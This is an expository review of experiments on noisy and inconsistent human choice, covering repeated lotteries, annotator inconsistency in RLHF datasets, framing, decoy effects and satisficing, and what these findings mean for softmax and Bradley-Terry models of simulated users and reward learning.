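Spicer and colleagues found that agreement between a person's answers to the same question fell by roughly three percentage points for each round separating them, and rose as the person gained experience. If every answer were a fresh draw from fixed probabilities, neither the distance between rounds nor experience would affect agreement.

Practice made people's choices more predictable. The choices increasingly followed simple rules of thumb and did not move closer to the lotteries' expected value or expected utility, so the rise in agreement may not mean that practice removes random slips and reveals people's true preferences.

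When a learner repeats the same question many times, dependence between a person's answers matters more than the overall noise level. If the question is put to a person eleven times and they settle on a shortcut after the third, the remaining eight answers mostly repeat the shortcut. The learner counts those answers as eight separate pieces of evidence, so it will become confident in the shortcut.

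### Changing answers on purpose

The softmax rule treats a changed answer as an error on at least one of the two occasions, but most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students didn't describe their changes that way. The experimenters asked them afterwards why they had given different answers to questions they had been told would be repeated, and two assistants who didn't know the research question sorted the replies. Of 52 students who had changed answers, 41 said they had done it deliberately, six said they had changed their minds, and one was indifferent. Most of those 41 talked about hedging or spreading risk. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options".

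According to expected utility theory, a 50-50 mix of two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, so it can't beat the better one. If people really prefer the mix, neither of their answers is a mistake, and there may be no "better option" for β to describe.

We can't tell from reversal rates alone whether people mix on purpose. A softmax user who draws fresh noise each time would reverse equally often whether the repeats were far apart or in a row, and on the hard questions the averages were close, at 46% and 41% respectively. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data don't rule out such a user, and they rely partly on response times. On hard questions asked in a row, students took a median of seven seconds the first time and two seconds after that, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, as if they had made a plan and were carrying it out. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues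 reply that people also speed up because they have already read the lotteries. They add that announcing the repeats may have made students think they were supposed to vary their answers.

The reply also includes a more direct test. After the repeated questions, students saw each pair again and could choose a mix by picking an urn with zero to four balls for each lottery. They chose a mix containing both lotteries 945 times, but its proportions matched their choices over the four earlier repeats in only 15% of those cases.

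An exact match is a demanding standard, because someone who wanted a 50-50 mix and flipped a mental coin at each question would get exactly two of each only 38% of the time. For the mixes that students chose, flipping a mental coin in this way would produce a match in about 40% of cases. The observed match rate of 15% is still far below that, and in 61% of the cases the student had given the same answer all four times. So when repeats are spread out, a wish to mix explains little of the noise.

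When people can openly choose to randomize, how often they do so depends heavily on how the experimenter offers the option. In Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, people could pay a small fee to choose an option themselves or let a computer pick at random for free, and most let the computer pick at least some of the time. In Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), *Ranges of Randomization*, most people randomized on most questions. But when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues charged for a coin flip, people took it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never took it.

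People also seem to differ in stable ways. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which people made each choice 20 times. Some mixed their choices in every type of problem, while others always picked the same option. No single β describes everyone in such a group. But annotators rarely get the same comparison several times in a row with advance warning, so deliberate mixing is probably a bigger concern for systems that repeatedly ask one user to confirm a choice.

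### People who rate AI outputs

Lottery players know what they are choosing between, but the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who label AI outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often have no settled preference to report. It draws on survey research in which the same people, asked about political issues months apart, often give nearly unrelated answers.

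They looked for repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The softmax rule could produce such scores only if the simulated person chose almost at random, and the average of the three scores would not reflect any opinion.

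In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues give an overall inconsistency rate of 36%, but this includes pairs of prompts that differ in harm. The three pairs that mean the same thing in different words are a fairer test. Annotators rated the two prompts in these pairs more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Because the wording changed, these figures mix ordinary noise with framing effects, which need separate experiments.

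Most importantly, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label between harmful and not harmful on 18.6% of prompts. If noise were symmetric and unrelated to people's views, removing noisy annotators would make the averages more precise without systematically shifting them.

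However, on a bounded scale, random noise can look like a consistent bias. Someone who clicks at random averages 50. If most of the prompts deserve more than 50, random clicking lowers the average rating and looks like leniency. A softmax user with a low β would do the same. Someone who rates almost everything near 100, by contrast, has little room to be inconsistent. Researchers could distinguish random clicking from leniency by looking at clearly harmless prompts, which random clickers should rate too high and lenient annotators should rate low.

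The 18.6% should also be compared with the result of removing the same number of annotators at random, which would flip some close majorities too. Flipping a label doesn't necessarily correct it, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the reward model.

They also consider the objection that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for all this. They answer that someone with no opinion and someone torn between two real considerations need different treatment, even if their answers vary by the same amount. That seems right for a developer deciding what to do with the data, who can ignore the first person's answers without losing anything but can learn from the second person's that the case is close. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so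 developers probably need to repeat some questions to detect it.

### Moral judgments that change over days

A person might reverse an answer because they made a mistake or because they changed their mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of children and their past drinking. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up twice in every session. The experimenters shuffled the order of the features and the sides on which the patients appeared to make repeats harder to recognize.

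On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. If everyone were equally noisy, two of a person's answers to the same scenario would disagree 11% to 32% of the time. People were less stable on close calls, as the softmax rule predicts. Keswani and colleagues judged how close a call was from each person's answers to the scenarios that didn't repeat, so this test isn't circular either. People who took more features into account were also less stable.

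To see whether people's reasoning had changed, the experimenters fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 147 people whose answers and models were both stable relied more and more on their most important feature. This resembles the shift to simple rules that Spicer and colleagues saw with lotteries. People may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired.

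The 153 people who were unstable on both counts appeared to keep changing the weights they gave to different features. Part of this change is probably not real, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers gives somewhat different weights each time, even if the person's real weights never change. The experimenters also measured the shift by adding up squared changes from session to session, and this total can only rise.

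Prediction errors are better evidence. The experimenters trained a Bradley-Terry model on one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 unstable people, errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Softmax noise around fixed utilities reduces a model's accuracy equally on every later day. If errors grow with time, something about the person is changing, and tests on a simulated user with fixed utilities will overstate how long a model trained once stays accurate.

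Keswani and colleagues stress that choices alone don't show why someone's answers changed. A system should probably follow a change that came from reconsidering and ignore one that came from tiredness, but both can produce the same sequence of answers.

### A repeat-question test

Developers can check whether softmax noise suits their task by running a small version of these experiments with the people their system will learn from. The sample size below is based on participants changing their answers about as often as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found.

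1. **Choose 20 questions.** Include close calls, clear cases and some questions where one option is better in every respect. Use the kind of material the system will really ask about.
2. **Ask each question four times.** Put two askings in the first session, well separated, one a day or two later and one after two weeks. Shuffle the sides, keep the wording fixed, and don't announce the repeats.
3. **Add questions that appear only once**, and estimate each person's utilities from these alone. Twenty were enough for Alós-Ferrer and colleagues to estimate one attitude to risk. Keswani and colleagues had eight weights to estimate and more than a hundred such answers from each person.
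4. **Recruit about 100 people.** This gives 2,000 sets of four answers. If answers from the same person are mildly correlated (about 0.1), a reversal rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With a smaller budget, it is better to cut questions than people. A hundred people with five questions each provide about twice as much information as 25 people with twenty.
5. **Give the simulated user the same schedule** and compare its reversals with people's, question by question. Analyze the human data with and without those who failed attention checks, because the system may have to learn from them too.

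The order of the answers provides a test that doesn't depend on utilities or β. Suppose someone chose A twice and B twice. If each answer is a fresh draw from fixed probabilities, all six possible orders are equally likely. A third of such people should switch once (AABB or BBAA), a third twice (ABBA or BAAB) and a third three times (ABAB or BABA). Too many single switches suggest that people changed their minds or learned a shortcut, while too many triple switches suggest that they alternated on purpose.

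If someone chose one option three times and the other once, the odd answer should come first or last half the time. In a sample of this size, about 270 sets would split three to one and about 110 two to two. An odd answer that came first or last 60% of the time instead of 50% would be more than three standard errors from the prediction. (The developer should calculate the errors by resampling whole people, since one person's sets aren't independent.)

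Several other patterns would also count against softmax noise:

- Answers two weeks apart agree less often than answers from the same session.
- More people move from A to B than from B to A between the first and last asking. Random slips around fixed utilities should balance out.
- Questions with similar estimated gaps have very different reversal rates, as the lotteries with and without tradeoffs did.
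- Reversals level off at a few percent on the clearest questions instead of continuing to fall. This suggests lapses of attention, which a designer can simulate with a small flip rate.

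## Checking for framing, menu effects and satisficing

A repeat-question test keeps the wording fixed, so it can't detect errors that depend on the wording. If the test also shuffles the sides, someone who always picks the left-hand answer will reverse their choice half the time and look like a random chooser. To find such habits, an experimenter has to change how the options appear while keeping their outcomes the same. For simulated users, the changes that matter are the wording of the options, the other options on the menu, and the order in which people see them.

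### Wording: the disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known wording experiment. University students answering short classroom questionnaires chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In the version given to 152 students, the safe program would save 200 people for certain, and the risky one had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The version given to another 155 students described the same outcomes as deaths. Under the safe program 400 people would die, and under the risky one there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In the first group 72% chose the safe program, and in the second 22% did.

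A softmax user's log-odds of choosing the safe program equal β times the utility gap between the programs. The observed log-odds are +0.94 in the first group and −1.27 in the second. The safe program would need the higher utility in the first group and the lower utility in the second, so no single gap and β can fit both. Giving people different utilities doesn't help, because two similar groups would contain the same mix of people. The 50-percentage-point difference between the groups is nearly nine standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

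If a designer fits one softmax user to all 307 answers anyway, the simulated user picks the safe program 47% of the time. It seems to have almost no preference, although each group had a clear one. Collecting more answers doesn't solve this, because the error is systematic.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), also known as Many Labs, tested the framing effect and 12 other psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. The researchers changed the disease problem slightly to name each sample's country. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, including the framing effect, whose size did not vary substantially between samples.

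The same project included a question closer to what annotators do. In a 1941 survey, 62% of respondents said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect, although its size differed between samples. Annotators might likewise be more willing to say that a chatbot should not be "allowed" to discuss a topic than to say that developers should "forbid" it. To simulate this effect, a designer has to measure it in the population that will do the labeling.

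People choose much better when the comparison is easy to see. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, although it is $10 better whether the gamble goes well or badly. When the experimenters added up the amounts and showed the two combined gambles to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better one. A softmax user whose utilities depend only on the final amounts would need a negative β to match the first result and a very large β to match the second.

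### Giving utilities to descriptions

One reply is that the designer can assign utilities to descriptions instead of outcomes, which the softmax formula allows. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" then count as different options, and with β = 1 the designer can set the utility gaps to 0.94 and −1.27.

However, the reply would fit any other pair of percentages just as well, so it can't be used to predict choices under a third wording. It also removes a main advantage of simulation, that the designer knows the right answer. Suppose a system learns to describe every program by the lives it saves. If utilities are attached to descriptions, this counts as making the user better off, even though it saves no one. To score the system properly, the designer needs a second set of utilities attached to outcomes, and has to treat the effect of wording as part of the noise model.

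Tversky and Kahneman write in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the modern theory of risky choice began as a model of an idealized decision maker, not as a description of real people. A simulation needs both kinds of model, because the outcome utilities define the ideal choice and the noise model has to describe what people do.

Tversky and Kahneman's own theory, prospect theory, lets wording matter in a more limited way. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording helps to set. Each additional life saved or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. For example, if a gain is worth the square root of its size in hundreds of lives, and a loss is worth minus λ times the square root of its size, the safe program leads by 1.41 − 0.82 = 0.60 when the wording is about lives saved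 and trails by 0.37λ when it is about deaths. With β = 1.58 and λ = 2.2, the softmax rule gives both observed shares.

That fits two parameters to two shares, so we need to test the model on other data. We can use the dollar decisions, keeping λ at 2.2 but refitting β because the scale has changed. With amounts in dollars, β is 0.22 when fitted to the 84% of people who took the certain $240. The model then predicts that 15% will accept the certain loss of $750, and 13% did.

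But the same model fails on another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. Offered $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, 78% of people took the $30. The model predicts 51%. When people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. No model that multiplies values by the stated probabilities can produce both majorities, because dividing both probabilities by four can't change which option is better. Prospect theory handles this with another term that gives certain outcomes extra weight.

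Even that is not enough, because a designer who wants to simulate framing also has to specify how the user reads each description. In a third version, people had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing in the first stage, and otherwise got the choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game started, so the overall chances of winning were again 25% and 20%, yet 74% chose the $30. People seem to have ignored the first stage. Tversky and Kahneman say that how people read a description depends partly on its wording and partly on norms, habits and personal characteristics. Specifying this is manageable for a fixed questionnaire, but much harder when a system writes its own text.

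A developer can test for framing by wording the same comparison differently for two randomly chosen groups. About 15 people per group would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the disease problem, but detecting a ten-point shift with 80% probability takes nearly 400. To find out whether individuals change their answers, the developer can show the same people both wordings two weeks apart, with half seeing each wording first. Random slips cause about as many switches in one direction as in the other, so a clear surplus in one direction is evidence of framing.

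### Menus: the decoy effect

Adding an option to the menu reduces a softmax user's probability of choosing each existing option by the same proportion. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested this by adding options that almost nobody wanted. They asked 153 business students to make choices within six categories (beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, film and television sets), describing each option by two attributes.

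In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The experimenters then added a decoy, a third six-pack that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the first beer (the target), which has the same price and higher quality, but not clearly worse than the second (the competitor), which costs more.

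Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, so under the softmax rule, adding a decoy should have lowered a target's share from 50% to 49%. Instead, decoys raised the target's share by about nine percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups of students.

This violates the fourth commitment of the softmax rule, that the odds between two options don't depend on the rest of the menu. It also violates a weaker condition called regularity, that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. The second violation rules out some obvious repairs. In the utility-plus-noise model, the user picks the option with the highest total. A new option can beat the previous winner, but it can't make a previously losing option win unless it changes the totals of the old options. This holds for any noise distribution, so giving similar options correlated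 noise doesn't produce a decoy effect. Neither does simulating a mixture of different softmax users.

Decoys are also a problem for the softmax rule when people see only two options at a time. Suppose people choose the target over the decoy 98% of the time and are evenly split between the target and the competitor. Under the softmax rule, they must also choose the competitor over the decoy 98% of the time. But choosing between those two means trading off price against quality, and many people who want cheap beer might pick the decoy. As Huber and colleagues point out, a single utility scale can't place the decoy far below one option and close to another when those two options are close together.

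It is less clear why decoys work. One explanation is that a beer with a rating of 40 widens the range of quality on the menu, so the competitor's lead of 20 points looks smaller. But then a decoy rated 30 should have had a stronger effect, and each kind of decoy raised the target's share by 13 points on average. Another explanation is that people assume every product on a menu is popular with someone, and take the decoy as a sign that others like products of that kind. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) found support for this explanation in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*. If it is right, people are using the menu as evidence, which may be sensible, but the softmax rule still gives the wrong prediction.

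The size of the effect varies a lot. Huber and colleagues found an average shift of 16 points for television sets but only two for lotteries. When 93 students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. The experimenters think the drop was small because students repeated their earlier answers. Mishra and colleagues found that the effect depends on how much people know about the product, how involved they are in the task, and how similar the decoy looks to the target, among other things.

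*Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) cites evidence of such context effects from laboratory experiments and field data. But *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) argues that the decoy effect may be limited to products described entirely by numbers, and that it usually disappears when people taste a drink or see a picture.

If so, the decoy effect probably matters more for some AI systems than for others. A shopping assistant that lists flights by price and duration presents them much as Huber and colleagues presented beers. Essays, however, come without quality ratings, so a reader comparing two may not notice that one is better in every respect. A developer should test for the effect on the material the system will show before building it into a simulated user. Reliably detecting an effect of nine points takes about 480 people per menu. If the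 effect appears, the developer can add a bonus to any option that clearly beats another on the same menu. With β = 1, a bonus of about 0.4 turns an even split into 59% for the target, 39% for the competitor and 2% for the decoy.

### Order: taking the first option that is good enough

Order affects choices when people satisfice. In Herbert Simon's 1955 model, they examine options one at a time and stop at the first that reaches their aspiration level, the value that counts as good enough.

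Suppose a satisficer with an aspiration level of 5 reads a list of options worth 6, 9 and 7, in that order. The satisficer takes the first option and never sees the second. If we shuffle the list, the satisficer still takes whatever comes first, because all three options meet that level. A softmax user with β = 1 takes the option worth 9 in 84% of cases, the 7 in 11% and the 6 in 4%, regardless of the order.

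A learner that assumes softmax choices will model the satisficer incorrectly whether the order of the options is fixed or random. If the order is fixed, the person chooses the 6 every time, and the learner wrongly ranks it as the best option. If the order is random, the person chooses each option a third of the time, and the learner estimates either that the options are equally good or that β is 0. Both estimates are wrong, because the options differ in value and the person never chose at random.

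Some satisficing also remains in pairwise comparisons. An annotator with an aspiration level of 6.5 who reads two answers worth 7 and 9 takes whichever comes first. If the order is shuffled, the annotator picks each one half the time, and a Bradley-Terry model gives them the same score. If the answers are worth 6 and 9, the annotator always takes the 9. The resulting reward model scores acceptable answers above bad ones but doesn't score excellent answers above acceptable ones.

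### Two users with the same average accuracy

A designer might try to allow for satisficing by lowering β until the simulated user picks the best option as often as people do. If the same three options appear in random order, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 6.5 rejects the 6 and takes the 7 or the 9, whichever comes first, and so picks the best option half the time. A softmax user with β = 0.28 also picks it half the time. The table shows how often each user picks the best option, depending on its position.

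| Position of the best option | Satisficer, aspiration level 6.5 | Softmax, β = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A system that arranges lists could make the satisficer right every time by putting the best option first. Every arrangement gets the same score with the softmax user, so training with that user wouldn't favor this order. If the system removes the option worth 6, the softmax user's accuracy rises to 64%, while the satisficer's stays at 50%. Like the average shortfall in the maximum-entropy argument, average accuracy doesn't determine how someone will do when a system changes the lists, and trained systems often change them.

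Adding a bonus for the first position would make the softmax user sensitive to order, but not in the way a satisficer is. The bonus multiplies the odds of choosing the first option by the same factor whether that option is good or bad. A satisficer always takes the first option if it is good enough, and is no more likely to choose an unacceptable option because it comes first. A developer can tell the two kinds of user apart by sometimes putting a poor option at the top.

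### Watching people search

Satisficing is hard to test for using final choices alone, as lecture slides from Columbia University explain. A satisficer who always searches in the same order makes the same choices as someone with a fixed ranking. If the search order can change freely, satisficing can explain any choices, because the analyst can assume that every option was good enough and that the person happened to look at the chosen one first.

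In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) solved this by recording how choices changed as people searched. Each option was an amount of money written out in words as additions and subtractions, so it had a definite value that took some effort to work out. A menu had 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations.

In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time. The rate was 7% in rounds with ten simple options and 65% in rounds with forty complicated ones. On average, they lost 17% of the available money.

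In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes. Their pay depended on which option they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to always select the best option they had found so far, so the experimenters could follow the search as it happened.

When students changed their choice, they usually moved from a lower amount to a higher one. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten changes fitted this pattern, as we should expect if people work out one option at a time and keep the better one. Students also tended to stop once they had found an amount above a certain level. A model with one such level for each type of menu correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple options and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for stopping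 at random. A fixed time limit didn't explain the data, because students who found a good option early stopped early.

This experiment is relevant to users simulated with softmax because Caplin and colleagues also tested a model in which people look at every option but make random errors in judging its value. They let the size of the errors depend on the number and complexity of the options, which is similar to fitting a separate β to each type of menu. Even so, the fitted model did better than the students on large, complicated menus. Fitting it required very large errors, and people who make such errors should often switch from a better option to a worse one, but the students rarely did.

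A satisficing simulated user needs a calibrated aspiration level. Caplin and colleagues estimated the following levels for students who searched one option at a time.

| Options on the menu | Three operations each | Seven operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

People's aspiration level was higher for longer menus and lower when the options were harder to evaluate. Under the experimenters' model of optimal search, menu length should not affect it. A designer therefore can't measure the aspiration level on a list of ten options and use it for a list of forty.

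The designer also can't assume that everyone reads from the top. Only 53% of the students in the second experiment clearly did. They were less likely to find the best option when it was further down the screen, while its position made no significant difference for the others. In a third experiment, with options of mixed complexity, many students also started with the simple ones. Users of a chat interface might likewise start with short answers.

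These results come from students doing arithmetic for money, where an option's value is certain once someone has worked it out. But someone who has read two long AI answers may still not know which is better. A realistic simulated user therefore probably needs both an early stopping rule and some noise in judging what it has read.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes and found a combination of this kind. People chose well among the items they had looked at. Their rule for when to stop looking had features of both satisficing and optimal search, and they looked more often at certain parts of the display. A designer could approximate this by first randomly sampling which options the simulated user sees, with some positions more likely than others, and then applying the softmax rule to those options only.

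*Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) derives two predictions from Simon's model that developers can check if their interface records which options users open. First, people who stop before opening every option should choose the last one they opened. A softmax user who reads all ten options on a list in random order would choose the last one they read only a tenth of the time. Second, people should be more likely to stop when the best option they have found so far is better.

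### Do limited-attention models explain people's choices better?

Economists have also developed models for inferring attention from choices alone. In a limited-attention model, a person has a fixed ranking of the options but doesn't consider all of them. The basic version assumes that removing an option the person overlooked doesn't change which others they consider. A variant for overwhelming menus assumes instead that a person who notices an option on a large menu would also notice it on a smaller one. In a shortlisting model, the person first eliminates some options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another.

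*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) tested these models on choices that Manzini had collected from members of an online knitting community. In one experiment, 277 people chose from every menu of two or more dresses from a set of four. In the other, 336 people chose from 16 menus drawn from five ponchos. A single ranking perfectly explained the choices of 70% of the people in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table shows how many of the remaining people each model explained perfectly, and how many simulated people choosing at random it also explained perfectly.

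| Model | Dresses: 82 people | Dresses: random choosers | Ponchos: 167 people | Ponchos: random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Limited attention, overwhelming menus | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Shortlisting, strictest version | 5% | 0.8% | 9% | 0.2% |

The basic limited-attention model seems to do best, but in the poncho experiment it also explained every random chooser, so its perfect score there is not evidence of how people choose. Nobody had chosen from menus of three ponchos, so the data didn't restrict what the model could assume about attention. The shortlisting model explained few people but even fewer random choosers, so its successes are more informative.

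For 68% of the remaining people in the dress experiment and 80% in the poncho experiment, a single ranking with a few mistakes fit their choices better than it would fit those of nearly all random choosers. No perfect fit of either limited-attention model passed the same test. This is some support for simulating people with a softmax user, which has stable preferences plus noise, but it doesn't show that the noise follows the softmax rule. Also, nobody had more than five options to look at, so people had little reason to stop looking early.

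Each person also saw each menu only once, so the data can't distinguish random slips from overlooked options. Repeating the menus would help, because a random slip usually won't recur, while someone who overlooks an option because of its position may do so every time.

Attention models also leave a lot of doubt about what people prefer. In an example from Akgün and Gerasimou, a person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, and takes x when all three are available. This person may rank the options x, y, z and overlook x when the only alternative is z. Or the ranking may be y, z, x, and the person overlooks y when x is there, and z as well when all three are there. Both explanations fit all four choices, but x is the best option in the first and the worst in the second.

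A softmax learner's scores don't show this ambiguity. With β = 1, the best fit to the four choices gives y and z equal scores and x a score 0.94 higher. If the second story is true, this ranks the person's least favorite option first.

### When the learner assumes that the person saw everything

To apply the softmax rule, a learner needs to know which options the person considered, because the denominator sums over all of them. Choice-set misspecification, a mismatch between the options the learner assumes and the ones the person considered, can reverse the meaning of a choice. Caplin and Dean (2011) note in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that choosing one option over another reveals a preference when information is complete, but after an incomplete search the person may not have known about the better option.

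Suppose a person choosing from the earlier list, with options worth 6, 9 and 7, takes the first option without reading further half the time. The other half of the time, they read all three and follow the softmax rule with β = 1. A learner that uses the correct β but models the person as always reading every option would infer the following utility gaps from a large number of choices.

| Comparison | True gap | Inferred, fixed order | Inferred, shuffled order |
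|---|---|---|---|
| 9 over 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 over 6 | 3 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 over 6 | 1 | −2.2 | 0.2 |

With a fixed order, the learner gets the gap between the second and third options right, because this person reads either both or neither, but it ranks the worst option first. Shuffling corrects the ranking but not the gaps. Refitting β can't correct them either, because one has shrunk by half and another by more than four fifths.

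The damage can be worse when the learner generalizes from features of the options. For example, someone who dislikes both factual errors and long answers might choose a 300-word answer with one error over a 200-word answer with three. A learner that knows these were the only two options can infer that errors matter to this person. If the learner wrongly believes the person also saw a 100-word answer with no errors, it has to explain why they rejected an answer that was both shorter and more accurate. The easiest explanation is that they like long answers, since the rejected answer with three errors is still evidence that they dislike errors. If the learner's records also omit the answer with three errors, the only recorded alternative is shorter and more accurate than the chosen answer, so the learner concludes that this person likes length, errors or both.

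Recording what people look at reduces the problem, but people can scroll past an option without considering it. Caplin and colleagues classified some students as reading from top to bottom, and tested the assumption that these students had worked out every option above their current selection. The students' choices fitted this assumption in about 92% of cases when the options were simple, but in only about 58% when they were complicated. A log of what appeared on the screen would probably also overstate what users considered, especially when the answers are long.

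When it is unclear whether a person considered an option, leaving it out of the learner's menu is usually safer than including it. If they chose the best option they considered, it is also the best in any subset of those options that contains it, so the learner loses some evidence but isn't misled. If the menu includes a better option they never saw, the learner can wrongly infer that they preferred the one they chose.

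## Checking the preferences a model infers from softmax responses

When a person compares only two answers, the options they saw are usually known, so the learner doesn't have to infer them. A learner that assumes softmax noise can still infer the wrong preferences. It estimates the strength of each preference from the person's error rate and relies on averaging enough answers to settle any close question, but real people's errors may not support either step.

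### Reading strength from error rates

Suppose a softmax user with β = 1 chooses A over B 55% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The log-odds are 0.2 and 2.0, so a learner that knows β can tell that A is slightly better than B and that B is much better than C. An error-free user with the same preferences would choose A over B and B over C every time, so the learner could infer only the order of the three options.

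When a developer has to trade one outcome against another, they need to know how strong the preferences are as well as their order. If C is worth 0, these shares make B worth 2.0 and A worth 2.2. A system that always produces B is then better than one that produces A half the time and C half the time, which averages 1.1.

The size of the gaps also affects training. Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the known solution, which multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by an exponential of its score. With a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds between two responses by 1.2, and a gap of 2.0 multiplies them by 7.4.

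In Proposition 2 of *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove that a learner can infer more about a person's preferences from softmax choices than from rational ones. In their example, a person chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth θ, a positive whole number that the learner wants to know. A rational person always takes the valuable action, so the learner can't infer θ from their choices. A softmax user with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. Every value of θ gives a different percentage, so a learner who knows β and the exact percentage can work out θ.

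The proof assumes that the learner has the exact percentages. A learner that sees only individual choices has to estimate them, which takes few choices when θ is 1 or 2 but very many when it is 9 or 10. In 100,000 choices, the softmax user would make about 12 errors if θ is 9 and about 5 if it is 10. The result also depends on asking a single fixed question. If the learner could replace the worthless action with alternatives of known value, four questions to a rational person would be enough to find a θ between 1 and 10.

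Chan and colleagues present this as good news, because it means human errors can help a learner. It is also a warning for developers who simulate users, since simulated errors contain this information only because the designer wrote it into the formula. A learner that infers strengths better from a softmax user than from an error-free one is probably relying on that formula. Softmax errors don't always help, however. In B-Pref, learners did worse with the softmax teacher than with the oracle.

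As the lottery experiments suggested, real people's error rates also depend on how hard a difference is to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those where the difference is hidden. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true gap in value times an attention multiplier, which works like a separate β for each question, plus a default term for habits such as favoring a familiar format.

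Suppose B has a serious flaw that most readers miss. A might then be worth 5 instead of 2.2 and still win only 55% of the votes against B. The system that produces A and C equally often would average 2.5, which is better than always producing B. A softmax learner would still choose B.

### A person who slips equally often on every pair

A person who ranks A over B over C might choose wrongly 10% of the time on every pair. The log-odds of a correct answer are then about 2.2 for each pair. Softmax scores can't reproduce this, because if A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, then A must lead C by 4.4. If the developer asks about all three pairs equally often, the best softmax fit puts A about 1.63 above B and B about 1.63 above C. It predicts 84% correct answers for A against B and for B against C, and 96% for A against C, instead of 90% for each.

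The model ranks the options correctly, but the gaps between its fitted values don't measure how much the person prefers one option to another. The fit would be the same whether the person thought A was a hundred times better than B or only barely better. The gaps also depend on which pairs the developer asks about.

| Pairs compared | A's inferred lead over B | B's inferred lead over C | Predicted share for A over C |
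|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 2.2 | 2.2 | 99% |
| All three equally | 1.63 | 1.63 | 96% |
| A–B and A–C | 2.2 | 0 | 90% |
| A–C and B–C | 0 | 2.2 | 90% |

In the third row, the learner scores B and C equally, although the person would choose B over C nine times out of ten. With a softmax user, every row would have the same scores, so a developer who tests only on softmax users would never notice that the choice of pairs matters.

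*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and real probabilities are identical. The weights matter only when no set of scores fits every pair exactly, in which case they determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

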